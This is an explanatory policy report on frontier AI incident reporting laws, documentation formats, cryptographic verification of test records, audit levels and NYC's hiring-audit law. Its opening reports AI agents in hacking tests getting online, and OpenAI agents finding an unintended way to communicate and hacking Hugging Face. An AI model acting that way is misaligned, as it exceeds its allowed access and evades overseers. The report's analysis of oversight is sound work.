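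The break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests probably wouldn't qualify, because the models got online through a network fault, not deception, and there is no sign that anyone was killed or injured. OpenAI's case is less clear. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents, whose cyber safeguards were off for a test, found an unintended way to communicate. They then got onto the internet together and hacked Hugging Face. It is arguable whether that involved deceiving OpenAI. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches looks like a much better fit for both cases.

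California's 15-day deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. Even if the law had covered Anthropic's April break-in, the deadline would have started only in late July, when the company found it. New York's 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, but a company that doesn't search its logs can still go months without learning of one.

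California and New York both exempt individual incident reports from public records laws, so the public can't read them, although the office that reviews them in each state can pass them to other parts of government. Each office must write a yearly report that combines the incidents it has reviewed and leaves out the companies' names. These yearly reports are due from January 2027 in California and from January 2028 in New York.

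### The federal challenge to state laws

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis from April, described the New York and California laws as possible prime targets. The White House has since called for federal law to override state rules on AI development.

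An executive order can't repeal a state law, so an override would need Congress or the courts. New York has continued to prepare and opened registration for large developers on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). More states may follow. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists an Illinois law that starts in 2027.

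If the federal government adopts incident rules at least as strict as those of the two states, both state offices can accept compliance with the federal rules instead. Developers could then write one report for several governments, though New York would still require a copy of each report. This would save them much more work than a common file format for several different reports.

### Official work on machine-readable versions

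Before the EU's AI Act took effect, *AI Cards* (Golpayegani et al., 2024) analysed the Act's documentation requirements and proposed a card in two versions. One would be a one-page visual summary of the system, its context and its risks for people to read. The machine-readable version would hold the same information as linked data, in which each term points to a shared definition, so that a customer's or regulator's program could interpret a "risk" or "safeguard" the same way as the developer's.

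Their example was a system that watches students during online exams. If the developer changed the system's purpose or added a safeguard, software could update the record and check it against the legal requirements. The card was a research proposal, which the EU has not made an official format. Two years later, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues found that the Act still provided no machine-readable way to demonstrate compliance.

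The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Commission's request covers subjects such as risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight, but not a file format for Annex IV. The work is late, which was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Companies that follow the finished standards will be legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, so the standards could eventually make documents much more alike even without a common schema.

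In the United States, the NIST draft by Amironesei and Dunietz on documenting models and datasets is the main official step towards machine-readable versions. NIST intends such drafts as starting points for standards bodies, which may change them considerably, and compliance would be voluntary. The state laws could make the resulting standard binding on some companies. They require a large developer to explain how its framework incorporates national and international standards, so a company that promised to use the finished NIST format might have to keep that promise.

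### Who reads the filings

In 2025, the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff. These staff also handle research, industrial policy and other parts of the AI Act, so the number who can assess a Model Report is much smaller. The Office can legally demand more information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer.

New York's AI oversight office hired its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September, a little over three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer who was head of compliance at an AI security company. The state can charge large developers for the office's running costs, which should make it easier to hire more people. The attorney general, who can sue for the larger fines, announced a separate AI enforcement unit on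 17 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

In California, the Office of Emergency Services collects reports through an online portal. The page that links to the portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, gives no figures for staff or reports received. The office must review every incident report from a developer, but only the attorney general can sue over a violation. Neither California nor the EU appears to have published an official count of incident reports yet, and New York hasn't started collecting them. None of the three seems to have announced an inquiry that used one of these filings.

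The office would probably find it harder to judge the documents than to read them all. If eight large developers registered in New York and each sent a summary of internal risks every three months, the office would receive 32 a year, which one person could read. Judging whether a summary omits an important test would take someone who knows how to run such a test, and a small office might not have anyone who does. Structured records would help the office compare a company's latest summary with the previous one, but would not help it decide whether either was any good.

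A common format would be more useful if states pooled their filings. Narayan proposes that New York share confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators use. New York's law already lets its office share internal-risk summaries and incident reports. If the states used the same names for models and types of incident, an official in California could quickly check whether New York had received a related report.

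### Whether to fix a format now

The case for waiting to require a format by law is that testing methods are still changing. A form written in 2024 might have had no field for whether the model suspected it was being tested, and a legal requirement is harder to amend than a voluntary schema. Companies would also have a reason to keep running outdated tests if the form still had fields for them. Buhl and colleagues' argument against detailed safety rules applies to forms too.

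One argument for agreeing on a format now is that companies will otherwise build their own systems, which will cost more to change later. FedRAMP ran into this problem when it tried to move hundreds of services with established paperwork to machine-readable packages. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so agreeing on a format now would cost much less than waiting until dozens more have joined them.

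Waiting also loses information. Batzner and colleagues could convert old test results into one schema, but usually nobody had recorded the token limit, so conversion couldn't recover it.

As with model cards, the argument for waiting is much weaker for test conditions than for the list of risks. Regulators could require the model version, the number of attempts and the tester's identity now, and let developers describe the risks in prose. California's legislature could also order an annual review of the required fields. It already requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

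New York is in the best position to try this. Its office can adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements without a new law, whereas California's has no such broad power, as DWT points out. New York's office could begin by adding the model's version and the corrective measures to the incident form.

Developers would probably object to filing detailed test records, and a similar objection has succeeded before. The US Commerce Department's draft rules on Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars would have required companies to file a bill of materials every year. According to Morgan Lewis, companies complained that the information was sensitive, and the department dropped the filing requirement. Companies now certify that they have checked their supply chains and keep the supporting documents, which may include a bill of materials, in case the department asks for them.

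An AI regulator could use the same arrangement for test records and specify the format in which companies must keep them. It would avoid accumulating dangerous details that someone might steal, and during an investigation it would get data it could search immediately, but it would have to know when to ask for the records. The US Food and Drug Administration has more power over medical devices that connect to the internet. Manufacturers must submit a bill of materials before selling a device, and the agency can refuse to accept an application if the cybersecurity documents are inadequate. California and New York have no equivalent power to block an AI model over a missing test record.

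## Checking the records, and how forms turn into box-ticking

A regulator can use cryptography to check whether anyone has altered a developer's test records since the test. Checking whether the records describe what happened is much harder and usually requires a person with access to the company.

### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature depends on two keys, which are very large numbers linked by a mathematical rule. The developer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Signing Model M's evaluation record would work like this:

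1. The developer's software computes a hash of the file.
2. It combines the hash with the private key to produce another number, the signature.
3. The developer publishes the record and the signature together.
4. A reader's software computes the hash again, recovers the original hash from the signature with the public key, and compares the two.

Here is a toy version of RSA, a common signature method, with keys small enough to check on a computer in seconds:

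```text
public key:    17 and 3233
private key:   2753 and 3233

hash of the record:                          2790
signature:   2790^2753, remainder after
             dividing by 3233              =   65
check:       65^17, remainder after
             dividing by 3233              = 2790
```

If someone later changed Model M's score from 18 to 8, the hash would change and no longer match the signature. They couldn't make a matching signature without the private key. Real keys have hundreds of digits, so nobody can work out the private key from the public key with current methods.

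A matching signature shows that someone with the developer's private key signed this exact file, but not that its contents are true. A record that wrongly listed "internet_access" as false would still have a valid signature. The signer can also enter any date unless an independent timestamping service signs the file too, and the signature doesn't show whether the developer left other results unpublished.

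Signatures are still useful when something goes wrong, because a company can't easily deny making a statement it signed. That would help California's attorney general, for example, in a case about a false safety claim.

### Logs that reveal missing runs

A developer could run a test several times, keep the result it likes and sign only that one. A tamper-evident log makes this harder by including the hash of the previous entry in each new one:

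```text
run 1   score 31   previous: none   hash: a41f
run 2   score 29   previous: a41f   hash: 7c02
run 3   score 26   previous: 7c02   hash: e95b
```

If the company deleted run 2, run 3 would point to an entry that no longer existed. The company could quickly repair the chain by recomputing every later hash, so an outside body has to keep a copy of the latest hash, here e95b. The company then can't change any of the three entries without being caught. A chain like this would have assured outsiders that Anthropic hadn't removed anything from the 141,006 test runs it searched for break-ins.

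The log covers only runs that went through the logging software, so it would miss a run on a different machine. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest combining such logs with compute accounting, which tracks what a company does with its chips. They consider this technically challenging. An unlogged run of 60 hacking tasks could also be hard to detect, because it would use a tiny share of a large developer's computing.

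### Tests inside secure hardware

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. With one, an outside evaluator could test a secret model on secret questions:

1. The enclave starts the testing software. The chip computes a hash of that software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement is an attestation.
2. The developer and the evaluator each check that the hash belongs to the program they agreed on.
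3. The developer sends the model and the evaluator sends the tasks, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The software runs the test and releases the score, with a signed list of hashes for the model, the tasks and the software.

An evaluator can test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the tasks, so the developer can't train the model on them. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI on NVIDIA H100 chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trials so far have used only small systems outside production.

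An attestation proves which program ran, but the program might be a bad test. A test made up of sixty very easy tasks would still get a genuine attestation. A hacking test also needs practice computers for the model to attack. These would probably sit outside the enclave, so the attestation wouldn't show whether someone had left them connected to the internet. There is also a small chance that someone has tampered with the chip itself. For the most demanding audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest taking sample chips apart to check for this.

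### Registering a test in advance

A registry of AI tests would work like the clinical trial registries described earlier. Model M's developer would file its plan before the test. If the plan were sensitive, the developer could publish only a hash of it and show the full text to an independent body.

Suppose Model M has a 50% chance of solving each of the 60 tasks. It should score about 30, which is too high for its safety case, since that requires a score below 27. But it might get a low score by luck:

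```text
one run:                      chance of scoring below 27   = 18%
lowest of five runs:          1 − (1 − 0.183)^5            = 64%
average of all five runs:     chance of being below 27     = about 4%
```

A developer that could choose which of five runs to publish would probably have a reassuring one. If it had instead registered a plan to report the average, it would almost certainly have had to admit that the model failed.

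An outside evaluator would still have to withhold the tasks until the plan was on the register. It could then run the tasks in an enclave that counted the runs.

### Four levels of outside audit

None of these methods can tell a reader whether the developer chose a sensible test or had a more dangerous model that it didn't mention. Brundage and colleagues argue that public documents can't either. Such documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or reveal whether the company softened or withheld a bad result, and some of the missing details ought to stay secret. Their answer is to let independent experts see confidential material and publish their conclusions. In January 2026 they proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

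| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, through an online connection, with filters on or off; a few internal documents; key staff | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the models' internals; samples of training and test logs; computing records; safety cases; past incidents | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
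| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights; training data; internal messages about safety; continuous monitoring | Compromised monitoring or chips; collusion |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, attested hardware and inspections at short notice by several independent teams | New ways of cheating; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

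They describe the costs as very uncertain. They considered AAL-1 possible already, expected AAL-2 by mid-2026, and thought the other two might be ready during 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The difference between the lowest two levels would matter a lot for Model M. At AAL-1, auditors could give the model their own hacking tasks, but they would have to rely on the company's account of how it ran the original 60 tasks. At AAL-2, they could repeat some of those tasks, read samples of the logs, and check that customers were using the same model the company had tested. Those checks should be enough to catch a developer that had published only its lowest score.

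The auditors would look at the whole company, because a true finding about one system can give a false impression of the rest. A company might protect its public chatbot well but let staff use an internal version with far broader permissions. Or it might store the weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards. An evaluation record can mislead in the same way, since Model M's record describes only one version of one model.

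Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and to expire when any of them changes. Software could check for such changes, as it could for a machine-readable safety case.

The proposal is ambitious, and there's no track record yet to show how much audits at the higher levels would catch. Several of its many authors work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain from more demand for audits. The proposal does address one obvious conflict of interest by requiring that someone other than the company pay the auditors at AAL-3.

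### How a form loses its purpose

Brundage and colleagues worry that AI auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, explained how this happens. Auditors often can't inspect the work, so they inspect the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation then learns to produce what auditors look at, such as policies, minutes and signatures. This paperwork can gradually stop matching the real work, or staff can start arranging the real work around the paperwork. The Nimrod's safety case is a good example of the first problem.

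AI safety forms could also turn into box-ticking. A company that decides for itself whether a rule applies may never fill in the form. If it does, it can write "we take this risk seriously" in a text field and the file will still be valid. If nobody reads the filing, the company has no reason to write anything better. The White House budget office made a similar complaint about the software security form it dropped in M-26-05.

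Careful readers can cause trouble too if they care about only one number. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in the 1970s. If regulators judged a developer on 60 hacking tasks, it might remove similar exercises from the training data. The model's score would fall, perhaps by a lot, but its ability to break into a real power station might hardly change.

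### New York City's hiring law

Some of this has happened under New York City's Local Law 144, which has been in force since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions must notify candidates, have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, and post a summary of the audit online.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 divided by 0.50, or 0.8. US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum and requires only that employers report the figures.

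For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than anything else, or lets it overrule other conclusions, such as a person's judgement. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging that decision. An employer that posted no report might have no covered tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have done an audit and decided not to post it. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether the employer broke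 the law.

Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit. The maximum fine for one violation is $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit might supply the evidence for it.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for employers' audit reports until November 2024 and found 44, covering 116 audits. The search took six researchers hundreds of hours. They knew of no central list, employers posted the reports in different places and formats, and some employers replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address.

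The contents of the audits were often poor. The law requires employers to disclose when they first used the tool, but the researchers couldn't find that date for 86% of the audits. One audit used scores from a random number generator in place of real applicants' scores. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the tool would have looked fair regardless of how it treated real applicants.

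In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. Here is their method applied to the example above, with 30 extra applicants of unknown sex:

```text
if all 30 were women and the tool rejected them:
    selection rate = 40 / (100 + 30)        = 0.31
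    impact ratio   = 0.31 / 0.50            = 0.62

if all 30 were women and the tool selected them:
    selection rate = (40 + 30) / (100 + 30) = 0.54
    impact ratio   = 0.54 / 0.50            = 1.08
```

The reported ratio of 0.8 could therefore mean anything from serious discrimination to a slight advantage for women. Under this extreme assumption about the applicants whose group is unknown, 70% of the ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. The figure falls to 28% if those applicants were spread across the groups in the same way as the rest.

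### Was the form or the law to blame?

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the city agency had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency. When the agency reviewed the audits, it didn't use its workbook for judging violations or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

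Many critics blame the weakness of the duty. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, told SHRM, an association for human resources staff, that the law was "absolutely toothless" because employers had so much discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect, how to interpret it, and even whether to examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

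The critics are surely right about the 391 employers, because no layout will persuade an employer to file a report it thinks it doesn't owe. They are less convincing about the 116 audits, because those employers had accepted the duty and many still left out required information. If the city had collected the audits through a form with a compulsory date field, it would have caught most of the missing dates at once. A field for the source of the data would have made the random scores easier to spot. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a machine-readable format, a version number for each tool and a central public collection, all of which would have saved them a great deal of work.

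But the state's auditors found far more problems in the same 32 audits, which were in the same awkward formats, so the format wasn't what stopped the city from finding violations.

*Pramana* (2026) proposes a more thorough technical fix, in which hiring software would produce an attested record of its claims about each candidate and the evidence for them. Auditors would not have to reconstruct the scores from old logs, and rejected applicants would have a record to challenge. But an employer that had decided the law didn't cover its tool would have little reason to install the software.

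Better evidence about enforcement may come soon. The city agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing from the law firm WilmerHale, describes an agency with a more aggressive commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. If many more employers now post audits while the rules stay the same, that would be strong evidence that enforcement was the main problem.

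### Language models as readers

Language models can now do some of the work that Gerchick's team did by hand, which weakens the case for a fixed format. Mamirov and colleagues' low-cost pipeline for scoring model documentation, described earlier, finds the relevant passages itself by searching the web. But they don't report how often the pipeline's three language models agreed with a human reader, so its accuracy is much less well established than its cost.

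*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did measure accuracy. In one test, models had to find the passages in a document that belong under a given heading of a model card or dataset card. The test used 276 decisions on which the human annotators all agreed. The best model's first choice was relevant 63.5% of the time, and its top five choices included 47% of the relevant passages. That model was fairly small and dates from 2025, so today's leading models would probably do considerably better.

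They also had ten models write whole cards from research papers. The best model filled in 79% of the model card fields that had an entry in the reference version. Three other language models rated its cards 4.5 out of 5 on average for faithfulness to the source. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the best model had also selected the passages used to make the reference cards, and one of the three rating models came from the same model family.

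Giving the winning model extra material, such as the code repository, made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it was overlooking information in long documents, which would be a serious weakness in a tool for detecting gaps. If a developer disclosed all 20 items that a regulator had asked for, but in prose, a model that found 79% of them would wrongly report about four as missing. In a JSON disclosure, a field would be empty only if the developer had not filled it in.

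A sensible compromise would be for a language model to draft the structured record and the developer to correct and sign it. The developer would type less but still be responsible for any gaps.

### Language models as writers

Language models also make a completed form less informative. A detailed "limitations" section used to be modest evidence that somebody had thought about the model's limitations. A developer can now generate one with a language model in seconds without testing anything, and much of it may be true, because similar models tend to have similar faults.

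In tests by Zhang and colleagues, model cards with more completed fields weren't always better. Google's Gemma 3 filled in 73% of the fields and scored 3.94 out of 5 for overall quality, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini filled in only 22% and scored 4.28. A regulator that counted completed fields would have preferred the lower-scoring cards. Across all ten models tested, coverage was highest for plain facts, such as a model's architecture, and fell below half for ethical considerations, on which the papers often contained little information.

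Automated readers may also be easy to fool, because a language model can invent the kind of detail that earns high scores from graders like those of Mamirov and colleagues. Researchers could test this with little effort by giving the graders a mix of real system cards and copies in which a model had made up the safety results. If the altered copies scored as high as the real cards, a regulator couldn't rely on the graders to screen filings.

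A better defence is to check some of the entries against something that the writer can't easily make up, such as the original test logs. FedRAMP already refuses to count generated text as telemetry. A regulator wouldn't have to check everything. If 10 of the 100 entries in a filing were false, checking 20 at random would be very likely to expose at least one:

```text
chance of missing all 10 = (80 × 79 × ... × 71) / (100 × 99 × ... × 91)
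                         = 0.095

chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.095 = about 90%
```

The regulator would need access to the logs, which neither California nor New York requires developers to file.
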